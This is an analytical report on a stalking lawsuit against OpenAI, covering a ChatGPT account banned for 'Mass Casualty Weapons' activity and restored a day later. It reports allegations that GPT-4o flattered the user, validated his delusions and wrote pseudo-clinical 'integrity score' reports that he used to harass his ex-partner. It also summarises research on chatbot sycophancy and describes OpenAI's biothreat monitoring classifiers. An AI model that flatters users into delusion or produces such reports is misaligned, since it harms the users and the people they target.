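# OpenAI's "Mass Casualty Weapons" flag and the restored account in the Doe stalking lawsuit

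## What is the Doe lawsuit about, and who is involved?

A woman suing under the name Jane Doe says OpenAI banned her ex-boyfriend from ChatGPT in August 2025 after finding "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in his account. She says the company reversed the ban a day later and apologized to him. Over the following months, OpenAI received warnings, first in disordered emails from the man and then from Doe, who reported him as her stalker. The company took no action that she could see.

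### The parties and the complaint

Doe, who lives in San Francisco, is suing four OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that governs the group, OpenAI OpCo runs ChatGPT, OpenAI Holdings owns the underlying technology, and OpenAI Group PBC is the for-profit company that took over the business in an October 2025 restructuring. The law firm Edelson PC filed her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) on 9 April 2026 in the Superior Court of California for the County of San Francisco, under case number CGC-26-635725. She brings six claims, including negligence and defective design, and wants damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT.

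The ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, is not a defendant. Doe's lawyers call him "the user" in their filings. He appears as "John Roe" in the hearing notes in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. Doe's lawyers have given OpenAI both real names but kept them out of the public filings to limit the risk of further threats.

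Other people have sued over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Edelson also represents the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose relatives link his suicide to the chatbot, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*. The Judicial Council of California has grouped several lawsuits over GPT-4o, the model at issue in Doe's case, in the San Francisco court, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. Doe is suing as the target of someone who used the chatbot, whereas Raine was the user himself.

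A complaint opens a civil case. In it, the plaintiff gives her version of events, identifies the laws she thinks the defendants broke and asks for a remedy. A complaint is not evidence, and no court has yet tested Doe's allegations. She pleads her own experiences from personal knowledge and the rest "upon information and belief," a legal phrase for things a plaintiff believes but did not witness.

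That formula covers a lot here because Doe has no direct access to the user's chat logs, as Edelson PC concedes in a footnote. Her account of what ChatGPT wrote comes from the documents he sent her, his own descriptions of his conversations, emails with OpenAI on which he copied her, and the changes she saw in him. The complaint is therefore well supported where it reproduces an email and much less so where it describes activity inside the account. It is also imprecise in places. For example, her lawyers say "nearly two months" separated the restoration of the account from Doe's report to OpenAI, but the gap was about eleven weeks.

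A second filing gives parts of the story better support. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), dated 10 April, is a request for a short emergency order against OpenAI. The lawyers attached a declaration (written testimony) by Doe and redacted copies of the emails and reports she relies on.

### The user's beliefs

Doe alleges that after months of heavy GPT-4o use, the user became convinced he had invented a cure for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. By her account, the model's replies called his work a "remarkable breakthrough" that could disrupt a trillion-dollar industry. When nobody in medicine took him seriously, the replies explained this by saying he had drawn the attention of "powerful forces" and was being watched. Helicopters near his home were treated as evidence of surveillance.

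In July 2025 Doe urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. Edelson PC quotes his emailed reply at length, which makes it one of the better-supported parts of the complaint. He wrote that he had never met a person qualified to assess him. He claimed to have watched men with sleep apnea reverse it on a casino floor after a few questions and twenty-five minutes. He said ChatGPT now "scores me as a level 10 in sanity." He had also asked it to list the skills needed to replicate his knowledge, and estimated that doing so would take a team of nine specialists.

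The lawyers' summary of this exchange goes further than the email. They say the user asked GPT-4o for its opinion on seeing a professional, and the model gave him the sanity score instead of urging him to get help. In the quoted passages, he asked the model what qualifications such a professional would need, and he mentioned the score separately, as a concession he had won. He wrote that ChatGPT "used to tell me I was metabolically broken" and that it changed only after "thousands of hours" of his input.

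If he described that correctly, ChatGPT did disagree with him at first, which seems to conflict with the complaint's opening claim that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to never say no." But this may not help OpenAI much. In August 2025 the company acknowledged, in a passage that Doe's lawyers quote, that its safeguards could become "less reliable in long interactions," and a model that gives way after enough repetition would be an example of that. It is unclear what the score meant, because the user gave no scale in his email and did not say what he had typed to get it.

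### The reports about Doe

The complaint doesn't date the breakup, but Maggie Harrison Dupré's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* places it in 2024, citing TechCrunch. Doe's lawyers write that after she ended the relationship, the user turned to GPT-4o to interpret what had happened and decide who was to blame. The answers portrayed him as rational and her concern for him as manipulation. He then had ChatGPT produce dozens of documents that looked like psychological assessments of her. By Doe's account in November 2025, he had been using ChatGPT against her for seven months, since about April.

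One of the reports was titled "Mirror of Divergence: Psychoanalytic Interactions Profile." In it, ChatGPT turned the user's accusations into numerical ratings of both people on various behavioral measures. He scored near perfect on several, and his "Final Integrity Score" was 96%, compared with 26% for Doe. The report praised his "clarity under attack" and presented the scoring as reproducible, although nobody had interviewed Doe or checked his claims.

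A different report rated Doe on twelve behavioral dimensions and arrived at the same 26%. In her November email to OpenAI, she complained of a score of "31.2 out of 120," which is exactly 26%. She wrote that email almost five months before she sued, which is a small reason to think that her lawyers are describing real documents. The documents don't establish how much of the result the user dictated. The chat logs would show whether he asked for a fair assessment and received a flattering one or told ChatGPT what to conclude.

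Other details made the reports look authoritative. Some listed a nonexistent citation style, "Symbolic + Clinical APA hybrid (pending)," whose name apparently refers to the American Psychological Association. The reports also attributed their analysis to an "Analytical AI Framework" working at a "$3,000/hr" level.

The user sent this material to Doe's family, friends, colleagues and clients. She alleges that the harassment reached her elderly parents and professional contacts in several states and countries, and that he spoofed her company email address and disclosed private medical information. The messages turned to threats around the new year. Doe had panic attacks, obtained an emergency protective order and twice considered suicide. Her lawyers, Edelson PC, blame the tool as well as the user, largely because of the volume of material it helped him produce. They argue that GPT-4o let him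 write long, official-looking documents faster than he otherwise could have, and that this made the harassment much harder to contain.

### GPT-4o and its agreeable style

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, and the model became known for its warmth and its readiness to agree with people, which researchers call sycophancy. An update in late April 2025 made the sycophancy much worse. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI called the new version "overly flattering or agreeable." OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the model had also been validating users' doubts, fueling anger and encouraging impulsive acts. The company traced the problem to training, in which it rates a model's answers on several signals and adjusts the model toward the answers that rate well. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favor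 agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but the company launched the update anyway because trial users liked it. It began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. That August it withdrew GPT-4o, then brought it back for paying subscribers who objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI finally withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to the company's announcement (OpenAI, 2026).

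The April 2025 update explains little about this user by itself, because it lasted a few days and his conversations went on for months. Doe's lawyers make a broader argument about design, alleging that OpenAI had dropped earlier rules that told the model to refuse harmful requests and reject false premises, and had replaced them with instructions to stay in the conversation. They attribute nearly everything ChatGPT wrote in the case to GPT-4o. The user had a Pro subscription, so he could have kept using GPT-4o after it returned in August, but without the logs Doe cannot show which model wrote which document.

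The tendency is not confined to one model. The Decoder cites a study in *Science* which found that language models endorse what users do 49% more often than humans do, even when the conduct is harmful or illegal. It also describes work by MIT and University of Washington researchers showing that a sycophantic chatbot could lead even an idealized, perfectly rational user into delusion. Restricting the chatbot to true statements did not fully solve the problem. Because this result concerns idealized users, it can show only that such delusion is possible, not that it happened in the Doe case.

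### The arrest and the release

Police arrested the user in January 2026, less than two weeks after he sent Doe a threatening text on 6 January. Prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. Doe's lawyers do not identify the target of the bomb threats or the victim of the assault, or say how many of the four counts are for each offense. In its application for the emergency order, Edelson PC also mentions a separate warrant for misdemeanor electronic harassment and stalking. Those offenses are closer to what Doe describes, so the felony charges should not be read as charges for stalking her.

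The criminal court found him incompetent to stand trial, which generally means a defendant cannot understand the proceedings or assist in his own defense. The court ordered him to a mental health facility, but the state took too long to move him there from jail, and on 8 April 2026 the court ordered his release. The charges ended the same day because of what Edelson PC calls a constitutional violation in how the transfer was handled. No criminal court has decided whether he committed the alleged crimes.

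Some coverage, including Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), describes him as leaving a mental health facility. The filings are more reliable on this point because they attribute his release to the state's failure to transfer him out of jail in time. The confusion may come from the complaint's opening pages, where the lawyers write that he was "committed to a mental health facility" and only later explain the failed transfer. According to Harrison Dupré, one of Doe's lawyers, J. Eli Wade-Scott, told the San Francisco Standard that the user had threatened Doe again since his release.

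### Timeline

- **2024:** Doe ends the relationship, according to press accounts.
- **July 2025:** Doe urges the user to seek professional help. He replies that ChatGPT rates him a "level 10 in sanity."
- **28 August 2025:** OpenAI bans his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejects his appeal the same day.
- **29 August 2025:** OpenAI restores the account.
- **13 November 2025:** Doe reports him to OpenAI, which replies the next day.
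- **January 2026:** Police arrest him.
- **13 February 2026:** OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT.
- **8 April 2026:** The criminal court orders his release.
- **9 April 2026:** Doe sues OpenAI.
- **13 April 2026:** Judge Harold Kahn orders OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May.

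## How was the account blocked and then restored?

OpenAI announced its ban on the user and the reversal in a few short emails, which suggest that the ban lasted less than a day. Doe's *Complaint* (2026) relies on these emails to allege that an automated system caught a dangerous man, and that a human employee then looked through his account and restored it. The emails are good evidence that OpenAI banned him, refused his appeal and then reversed its decision, but much weaker evidence of who made the final decision or what that person had read.

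### The emails of 28 and 29 August

On or about 28 August 2025, OpenAI told the user it had found "ongoing activity" in his account that its policies did not permit. It gave one category, "Mass Casualty Weapons," and cut off his access immediately. He soon wrote back asking for the exact words that had triggered the ban, so OpenAI seems not to have told him what the activity was.

The user appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal at 1:44 PM that Thursday. "After carefully reviewing your account, we are upholding our decision to deactivate your access," it wrote, and said it would not consider further appeals. At 12:13 PM the next day, Friday 29 August, it wrote: "We have determined that we incorrectly deactivated your account access." It apologized for any inconvenience and told him his access was restored, but gave no reason.

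In one of the complaint's headings, Doe's lawyers say the account was reinstated "Two Days Later," but in the text below it they say one day. The time stamps on the emails support the one-day gap.

Those time stamps come from the exhibits to Doe's sworn statement, *Declaration of Jane Doe* (2026), which also contain some facts missing from the complaint. In his reply to the reinstatement email, the user thanked OpenAI for "enabling account after my second appeal." Doe's lawyers quote other phrases from this reply but never mention a second appeal. Their quotation of OpenAI's email also starts just after the line thanking him for contacting its support team. The reversal looks spontaneous without these details, but they suggest that the user appealed again after OpenAI had said it would hear no more appeals, and that OpenAI granted his request.

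Doe's lawyers have also not documented the order of events they describe in the complaint. They quote an acknowledgment in which OpenAI told the user that its team was "currently reviewing the details" of his appeal. They place it before the refusal and argue that OpenAI was claiming to conduct a real review. But the only copy in the exhibits is timed 2:33 PM on 29 August, more than two hours after the reinstatement. OpenAI may have sent the same automatic reply on both days, in which case Doe's lawyers attached only the later one. Or the user may have filed another appeal that Friday because his account still wasn't working. Doe's argument doesn't depend on the order, since OpenAI also claimed in the refusal itself to have reviewed the account carefully.

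OpenAI told the user on 29 August that the ban was over, but he may not have got back to work until later. More than 48 hours after the ban, he told OpenAI "I am still blocked" and pasted in an error page with the code "account_deactivated." Yet he had already thanked the company for enabling his account, and he wanted his Pro subscription back. OpenAI may have restored only basic access, or he may have been logging in to a different account, as a support agent suggested on 31 August. In a later email he wrote that he had "re-purchased" Pro, whereas Doe's lawyers say that OpenAI restored it.

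### How Doe knows about the ban

Doe doesn't have the chat logs, so she knows about the ban only from what the user chose to share by blind-copying her on his emails, and her exhibits contain only part of that. The exhibit with the refusal, for example, includes only the last page of a seven-page printout with the subject line "All my work GONE in a FLASH."

The emails therefore reached the court through a man who, according to Doe, had lost touch with reality. It seems unlikely that he edited them, because other customers have received almost the same messages. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a customer reproduced a refusal from July 2026 that matches this one nearly word for word, including the line about additional appeals.

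The reinstatement email, too, closely resembles one OpenAI sent before the events of this case. Coinlive's *OpenAI Banned Then Unbanned AI Hacker Pliny* reports that in April 2025 OpenAI banned "Pliny," a pseudonymous hacker known for getting chatbots to break their own rules. OpenAI cited violent activity and weapons creation, then restored the account the same day. Its email to Pliny contained the same apology and almost the same sentence about an incorrect deactivation. OpenAI also has the originals of everything it sent to Doe's ex-boyfriend, so it could easily expose a forgery.

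### The evidence for a human reviewer

The stock wording makes the emails look authentic, but it also makes them less informative about how OpenAI reached its decisions.

According to paragraph 2 of the complaint, a human "safety" team member reviewed the account the day after the ban and decided that the deactivation was a "mistake." Doe's lawyers later call the reinstatement one of OpenAI's "human decisions." The emails do not name a reviewer. OpenAI wrote "we" throughout, signed as "The OpenAI team" and used a no-reply address. A support agent signed her 31 August email with a first name, but she was answering the user's complaint about his subscription and did not discuss the ban.

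In the emails as Doe's lawyers reproduce them, OpenAI wrote "incorrectly," not "mistake." The word "mistake" does appear in the exhibits, but in a message from the user, who asked what it would take to get OpenAI to "fix YOUR mistake." The lawyers may have put "mistake" in quotation marks sarcastically, as they presumably did with "safety" earlier in the same sentence, but readers can easily take it for a quotation. Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026) describes the allegation as the employee "calling the deactivation a 'mistake.'"

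OpenAI's claim to have reviewed the account "carefully" doesn't show whether a person did so either. *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, another forum post, describes a customer who received the same sentence after a ban for a different offense. The customer concluded that no human had read the appeal, because other people had quoted the sentence in unrelated cases. But an employee can review an account at length and still send a standard letter. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a 2026 forum exchange, OpenAI's support staff told a banned customer that a specialized team had reviewed the case manually. So people at OpenAI do review some appeals, although this exchange took place months after the user's ban and involved a different customer.

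Doe's *Ex Parte Application* (2026), the request for the emergency order, is a better guide to the strength of the allegation about a human reviewer. It describes the ban, the refusal and the reversal but leaves out the reviewer. In her declaration, signed under penalty of perjury, Doe says only that OpenAI "initially upheld the ban, but a day later, reversed it." Her lawyers note in the application that such a request must be supported by testimony from personal knowledge, and Doe has no personal knowledge of who reinstated the account.

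The first half of the story, that a machine caught the user, is also an inference. It is a reasonable one, because *Our commitment to community safety* describes OpenAI's use of classifiers and other automated detection systems. But in the ban notice, OpenAI wrote only that "we" had identified the activity. If a person confirmed the flag before the ban took effect, then one employee overruled another by restoring the account, and the story is wrong to contrast a vigilant machine with a negligent human.

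The emails do not establish that a person restored the account, though some of the coverage has treated that inference as fact. The Decoder summarized the allegation as "an employee restored it anyway." Nathan Mubasher, an attorney who commented on the complaint for the Daily Journal, called the reinstatement a decision "made by a human being with full information" and thought it harder to defend than anything the chatbot had written. He is probably right that such a decision would be hard to defend, but the emails also do not establish that anyone made it with full information. OpenAI did not address the reversal in its statement to the Daily Journal.

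Still, a person probably made the decision to restore the account. The user appealed again after a supposedly final refusal, and OpenAI reversed itself within a day. An employee taking a second look would explain the reversal more simply than an automated process that had just turned him down.

### When the two chats existed

The complaint's most damaging detail is the allegation in paragraph 2 that, when the employee reviewed the account, it contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation." Reading those titles on 29 August and restoring the account without looking further would be hard to justify.

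Doe learned of the titles from a screenshot of the user's ChatGPT window, which listed his conversations down the side, not from anything OpenAI wrote in August. In paragraphs 60 and 61, her lawyers say that he sent it to her on or about 25 September, almost four weeks after the reinstatement, and that she didn't notice the titles at the time. There they treat the chats as signs that he was getting worse after OpenAI restored his account. They add that OpenAI would have found the chats if it had reviewed the account properly when Doe reported him in November.

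In the application, the lawyers introduce the screenshot even later, after Doe's November report, as an example of how the harassment "continued to escalate." Doe gives no date for the screenshot in her declaration.

The lawyers' two arguments depend on different dates. The August reviewer could have ignored these chats only if they existed by 29 August. For the chats to be evidence that reinstatement made the user more dangerous, they should have started, or at least grown worse, after that date. A conversation that he began in the summer and came back to in September could fit both arguments. But a title stays in the list until the user deletes or renames the chat, so a screenshot from late September shows only that both conversations had begun by then, not when they began.

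The Volokh Conspiracy guesses that the chat title "Fetal suffocation calculation" referred to the user's theory about sleep apnea in pregnant women. His other writings support this a little, since he held some version of the theory well before the ban. On 13 July he wrote to Doe that the medical industry knew mothers were harming babies in the womb. Soon after getting his account back, he sent OpenAI a list of files from it, including an analysis of "400 Million In-Utero Asphyxiations Per Night." A chat about this theory could easily have existed on 29 August, but a reviewer who opened it would have found it much less alarming than its title suggests.

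There is no similar record of what "Violence list expansion" referred to. The list could have been of targets, but it could equally have been of historical examples or words.

Paragraph 2 also makes a claim about timing that the exhibits do support. Doe's lawyers say the account held chats naming people the user was targeting. On 2 August, nearly four weeks before the ban, the user emailed Doe that he had sent her "psychological evaluation reports" on both of them. If he made those reports in the same account, it contained material about Doe when OpenAI considered his appeals.

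It is harder to say whether anyone read it. OpenAI had banned him for weapons activity, and an employee checking that flag might have opened only the messages that triggered it. In paragraph 39, Doe's lawyers suggest that the user's paranoia and his conduct toward Doe led the detection systems to classify his activity as "Mass Casualty Weapons." But OpenAI did not mention harassment, paranoia or Doe in the notice as they quote it.

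The chat logs should settle the dates. Bloomberg Government reported that Judge Kahn ordered OpenAI to give copies to Doe's lawyers by 17 April 2026.

### Why OpenAI might have changed its mind

Doe's lawyers argue that the reversal "cannot be reconciled with the user's risk profile at the time." Whether that is fair depends on why OpenAI restored the account, and the emails fit several explanations. The flag may have been a false positive that OpenAI corrected. A second reviewer may have read the same messages as the first and disagreed. OpenAI may have restored the account automatically, perhaps along with many others after finding a fault in its systems. Or the flag may have been right, and a careless reviewer let the user back in.

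These explanations predict different things about the flagged messages and about the appeal file, meaning OpenAI's internal record of how it handled his case.

| Explanation | The flagged messages | The appeal file |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected false positive | Nothing that amounts to weapons activity | A note that the classifier misread the messages |
| Second reviewer disagreed | Material that reasonable people could read either way | Two reviewers, the same messages, opposite conclusions |
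| Automated or bulk reversal | Could be harmless or dangerous | No individual reviewer, and possibly many accounts restored together |
| Careless error | Real weapons activity | A reviewer who opened little or nothing and recorded no good reason |

OpenAI has wrongly deactivated accounts in bulk. In 2026 its support staff told rvarella that a known issue had caused some incorrect deactivations (*Account Deactivated*). A student who lost access that June wrote in *Account Suspension Appeal* that many people caught in the same glitch had already received the "we incorrectly deactivated your account" email. The wording therefore fits a bulk correction, but it fits an individual one equally well, because OpenAI sent nearly the same sentence to Pliny, who had been messaging someone at the company to get the ban lifted.

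Two other details make a bulk correction less likely in the user's case. OpenAI's refusal and reinstatement emails share a case number, and he says he had just appealed for a second time. A bulk correction could have reached him by coincidence in those twenty-two hours, but the glitch that forum users describe came nine months later. Evidence that OpenAI restored a batch of other accounts on 29 August 2025 would make a bulk correction more likely.

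Doe's lawyers treat OpenAI's refusal of the user's first appeal as a considered decision and the later reversal as reckless, but it isn't obvious that the refusal involved more care. The only sign that it did is OpenAI's word "carefully," which the company also sends to other people. The user complained that his first appeal got a "33 min technical review." If he counted from the moment he submitted it, OpenAI spent at most about half an hour on the refusal. It had most of a day before the reversal, though that may have been mostly waiting time.

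In the 2026 exchange about manual review, OpenAI's support staff said they could not reverse a final appeal decision or start a second review. If the same rule applied in August 2025, someone with more authority than ordinary support staff must have reopened the user's case. That would make it slightly less likely that the person restored the account without much thought, though senior people make careless decisions too. If the rule didn't exist yet, the exchange isn't evidence either way.

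The lawyers also argue from hindsight that the user's arrest in January 2026 "confirmed" that the original ban was necessary, because bomb threats and assault are consistent with the risk OpenAI had flagged. But whether the flag was a false positive depends on what the account contained when the classifier flagged it. The alleged bomb threat came more than four months later, and the charges ended without a verdict, so it is very weak evidence of what he had typed in August.

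The flag may also have been wrong even though the user was dangerous. A reviewer may have read the flagged messages, found a man writing obsessively about breathing, and correctly concluded that he wasn't making a weapon. The reviewer may then have restored the account without seeing the reports about Doe, because nobody had asked about harassment. In that case, OpenAI would have been right to overturn the flag but would have missed the danger to Doe. On the present evidence, this is at least as plausible as the complaint's version.

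The chat logs, together with a record of which messages triggered the flag, would show whether the flag was a false positive, but not who restored the account or why. To learn that, Doe needs the appeal file, a log of the conversations that any reviewer opened, and whatever OpenAI recorded about system faults that week. In the application, her lawyers asked for early access to internal communications about the flag and the reinstatement, which are the most likely place to find an explanation.

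### Whether OpenAI withdrew its finding

Doe's lawyers also argue from the wording of the reinstatement email. OpenAI said that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, but did not say that it had been wrong to find "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity there. The lawyers infer that OpenAI regarded "the consequence––not the conduct" as incorrect, meaning that it withdrew the penalty but not the finding. They repeat this argument in seeking punitive damages, arguing that OpenAI gave a dangerous product back to a man it still considered a violator.

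This describes the email accurately, since OpenAI never mentioned the finding in it. But it is a weak account of what the company believed, because the finding was the only reason OpenAI had given for the ban. Withdrawing a punishment as incorrect usually implies that the reason for it no longer holds.

OpenAI might have restored the account because it decided that the user had broken its rules but deserved a milder penalty than a ban. It does issue warnings, since it refused to lift one for the customer who posted in *Account Deactivated*. But if OpenAI had reduced this user's penalty, it would probably have told him. Instead it apologized and promised him "uninterrupted access," and Doe's lawyers complain that he got no warning. Pliny's reinstatement email, as Coinlive quotes it, also apologizes for the deactivation without mentioning weapons, so the omission seems to come from a template.

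The argument also fits poorly with another one in the complaint. Three paragraphs later, the lawyers say that OpenAI told the user in the email that its enforcement had been mistaken, which reinforced his belief that he and ChatGPT were right and everybody else was wrong. The email could have had that effect only if he read it as clearing him. He seems to have read it roughly that way, since he later described the ban as an accusation and as OpenAI's error. Doe can argue both that OpenAI privately stood by its finding and that it gave the user the opposite impression, but she needs evidence other than the email to show the private view.

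The email does not rule out that the finding stayed in OpenAI's records. A company can restore an account without deleting the flag, either because it still believes the flag is correct or because nobody bothered to clear it. If the flag was still on the account in November, an employee who looked up the user after Doe's report could have seen that OpenAI had once banned him over weapons.

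## What is the "Mass Casualty Weapons" flag, and what might have triggered it?

An employee who found the flag in November would have learned less from it than Doe's lawyers suppose. "Mass Casualty Weapons" is a category of prohibited activity that OpenAI named in its email to the user. Doe's lawyers also use the phrase in their complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), for the program that detects such activity, which they call a "classifier." They treat the flag as a finding that the user himself was dangerous, writing that OpenAI's system "picked up on just how dangerous he had become."

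Whether a message breaks the rule, whether the classifier flags it and whether its author is dangerous are separate questions. If a bored student asks ChatGPT how to make nerve gas, the question breaks the rule and the classifier should flag it, but the student is probably harmless. A man who plans to attack his ex-girlfriend with a knife is dangerous, yet a classifier built to find weapons of mass casualty should ignore everything he types about her. OpenAI describes its automated tools cautiously, as looking for signals that "may indicate" a violation.

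OpenAI's conduct in 2025 also fits the distinction. That summer, hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in Pearl (2026), *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. OpenAI banned them but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it sends such queries to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. So OpenAI apparently banned hundreds of people over such queries without concluding that they were about to hurt anyone. It may have been wrong about some of them. But if it banned them without finding them dangerous, Doe's lawyers need more than the ban to show that "OpenAI knew this user was dangerous."

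### What OpenAI had published

In their first footnote, Doe's lawyers say that OpenAI has "never publicly disclosed" the classifier and that it appears in none of the company's policies, safety documents or system cards (reports on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards). They seem to be right about the name. The usage policies in force when OpenAI banned the user dated from 29 January 2025. A year earlier, OpenAI had shortened its weapons rule to a warning not to "develop or use weapons," according to RSN's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*, a repost of an article from The Intercept. The next version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), took effect on 29 October 2025 and prohibits developing, procuring or using weapons, "including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive). "Mass Casualty Weapons" is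 presumably an internal name for most or all of the CBRNE group.

Elsewhere in the complaint, Doe's lawyers quote a rule against "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" and mistakenly say that it applied "at all relevant times." That wording comes from the October version, so it was in force when Doe reported the user in November but not when OpenAI banned and reinstated him in August. The earlier policy may well have prohibited the same conduct in other words.

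The footnote is much less convincing if it means OpenAI had kept its monitoring for such weapons secret. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published ten weeks before the ban, announced monitors for suspicious biological activity "across all product surfaces with frontier models." When a monitor detects an unsafe response, the system blocks it and starts an automated review, with human review if needed. OpenAI wrote that misuse could lead to suspension and, in egregious cases, a report to the police.

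OpenAI was preparing for models that would reach the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks. A model at that level in biology and chemistry could meaningfully help a novice with basic training create a threat. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as the first to reach this level. It had no definitive evidence that the product had crossed the threshold, but applied the safeguards as a precaution.

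OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), dated 17 July, explains how the monitoring works. A fast classifier first decides whether a piece of text is about biology at all. If it is, a slower reasoning model checks where the text falls in a list of biological threats. The list has three main categories:

- **Biological weaponization:** help that has hardly any legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders.
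- **High-risk dual-use biology:** substantial help with designing, modifying or spreading a self-replicating biological agent, even for a purpose such as a vaccine.
- **Low-risk dual-use biology:** general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do dangerous laboratory work.

OpenAI adds that it uses automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, to find and ban people who try to create such a threat. This was public six weeks before the user lost his account. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes much the same system.

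Doe's lawyers could fairly reply that it isn't certain the classifier OpenAI had described is the one that flagged the user. The system card covers ChatGPT agent, whereas they attribute his conversations to GPT-4o, and the June announcement does not define "frontier models." The published threat list is also about biology, while "Mass Casualty Weapons" sounds broader.

But without the chat logs, they also can't show that he was using GPT-4o at the time. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which it rated high-risk for biology that summer, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. The title of one of the user's files begins "Deep Research on Breathing," and deep research is also a ChatGPT tool that OpenAI built into the agent. This may be a coincidence, since people use the phrase in many other ways.

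The footnote infers that a dedicated flag "strongly suggests" mass-casualty content is widespread on ChatGPT. This doesn't follow, because companies also build detectors for things that are rare and catastrophic. OpenAI gave a similar reason in June, when it said that waiting for a biological attack before choosing safeguards would be unacceptable. The Journal's investigation does show that the problem was real, but hundreds of people are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, and Pearl reports that most of the queries were about poisons.

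### What might have triggered the flag

No public filing identifies the messages behind the flag. The simplest possibility is that the user asked about weapons, since OpenAI named only that category and went straight to a ban. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns people or blocks a response, and bans them only in "a very limited set of circumstances" for egregious behavior. The user also felt persecuted by the medical industry, which could have given him a motive.

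Nothing that Doe's lawyers have published from the user's writings is about making a weapon, though. He sent OpenAI a list of files, and none of the titles that the lawyers reproduce in paragraph 48 mentions a weapon. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lawyers reproduce only a small part of the list. He also sent the list to prove that he was doing science, so he had good reason to leave out anything incriminating.

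He may instead have been planning violence. The main evidence is the chat titled "Violence list expansion", but it is weak because nobody has shown what the list contained or that the chat existed by 28 August. The category also fits most violent plans poorly, because OpenAI seems to have looked for those separately. In June 2025 it banned the account of a person whom Canadian police later accused of a mass shooting. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), the systems that detected that account scan for misuse including "the possible furthering of violent activities." OpenAI also listed "violent activity" and "weapons creation" separately when it banned Pliny, as Coinlive reports. A plan to attack someone with a gun or knife would therefore probably have received a different label, though a plan involving explosives could have fallen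 under both.

It is also possible that OpenAI's systems mistook his writing about breathing for weapons research. This is a hypothesis, and it rests mostly on the titles of his files. They include:

- "Deep Research on Breathing: Aerosol Mechanics, Airway Biology, and Training Insights"
- "Controlled Stimulus Exposure and Airway Adaptation"
- "Emergency Executive Report: Unseen Fetal Hypoxia Catastrophe"
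- "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea: A Neglected Crisis"

These titles reflect the user's obsession with sleep apnea, but some of them could resemble weapons research to a system looking for biological weapons. OpenAI built its threat model around the ways an attacker might acquire or modify a respiratory virus, and such an attacker would want to know how aerosols travel and what happens when people inhale them. According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), the queries that the Journal uncovered included some about turning pathogens into aerosols. OpenAI also expected a real attacker to question the model persistently for weeks or months, which is how the user worked on his theory.

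Much of this material probably existed when OpenAI flagged him, so it could have triggered the flag. One file has 31 March 2025 in its name, and he sent the list within days of the ban.

The law professor Eugene Volokh guesses in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* that the chat titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" was also about sleep apnea. If so, Doe's lawyers have made the same mistake that the hypothesis attributes to OpenAI's systems. They cite the title as evidence that the user was planning violence against other people, when he was trying to estimate a harm that he believed he could prevent. If lawyers with months of background on the man misread the title, a classifier could have misread it too.

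A serious objection to all this is that the reasoning model is meant to distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology. An essay about sleep apnea contains no self-replicating agent, so it belongs in the low-risk category if it belongs on the list at all. An expert on biological threats should have recognized this even faster. OpenAI would have had to make quite a bad mistake to ban the user over his breathing essays.

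Some users say OpenAI banned them by mistake. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a customer who recruits for cybersecurity jobs blames a ban on résumés pasted into ChatGPT, from candidates whose job is to attack computer systems with permission. In *My Account got deactivated for asking a biology question*, snipemanmike reports losing an account in 2026 over a question to GPT-5.5 Pro that, snipemanmike says, had nothing to do with making biological weapons. OpenAI's support staff refused to reopen the case. Both users wanted OpenAI to lift their bans, and neither reported the same label as Doe's ex-boyfriend. No other user appears to have publicly reported a "Mass Casualty Weapons" ban, so it is hard to say how OpenAI normally applies the category.

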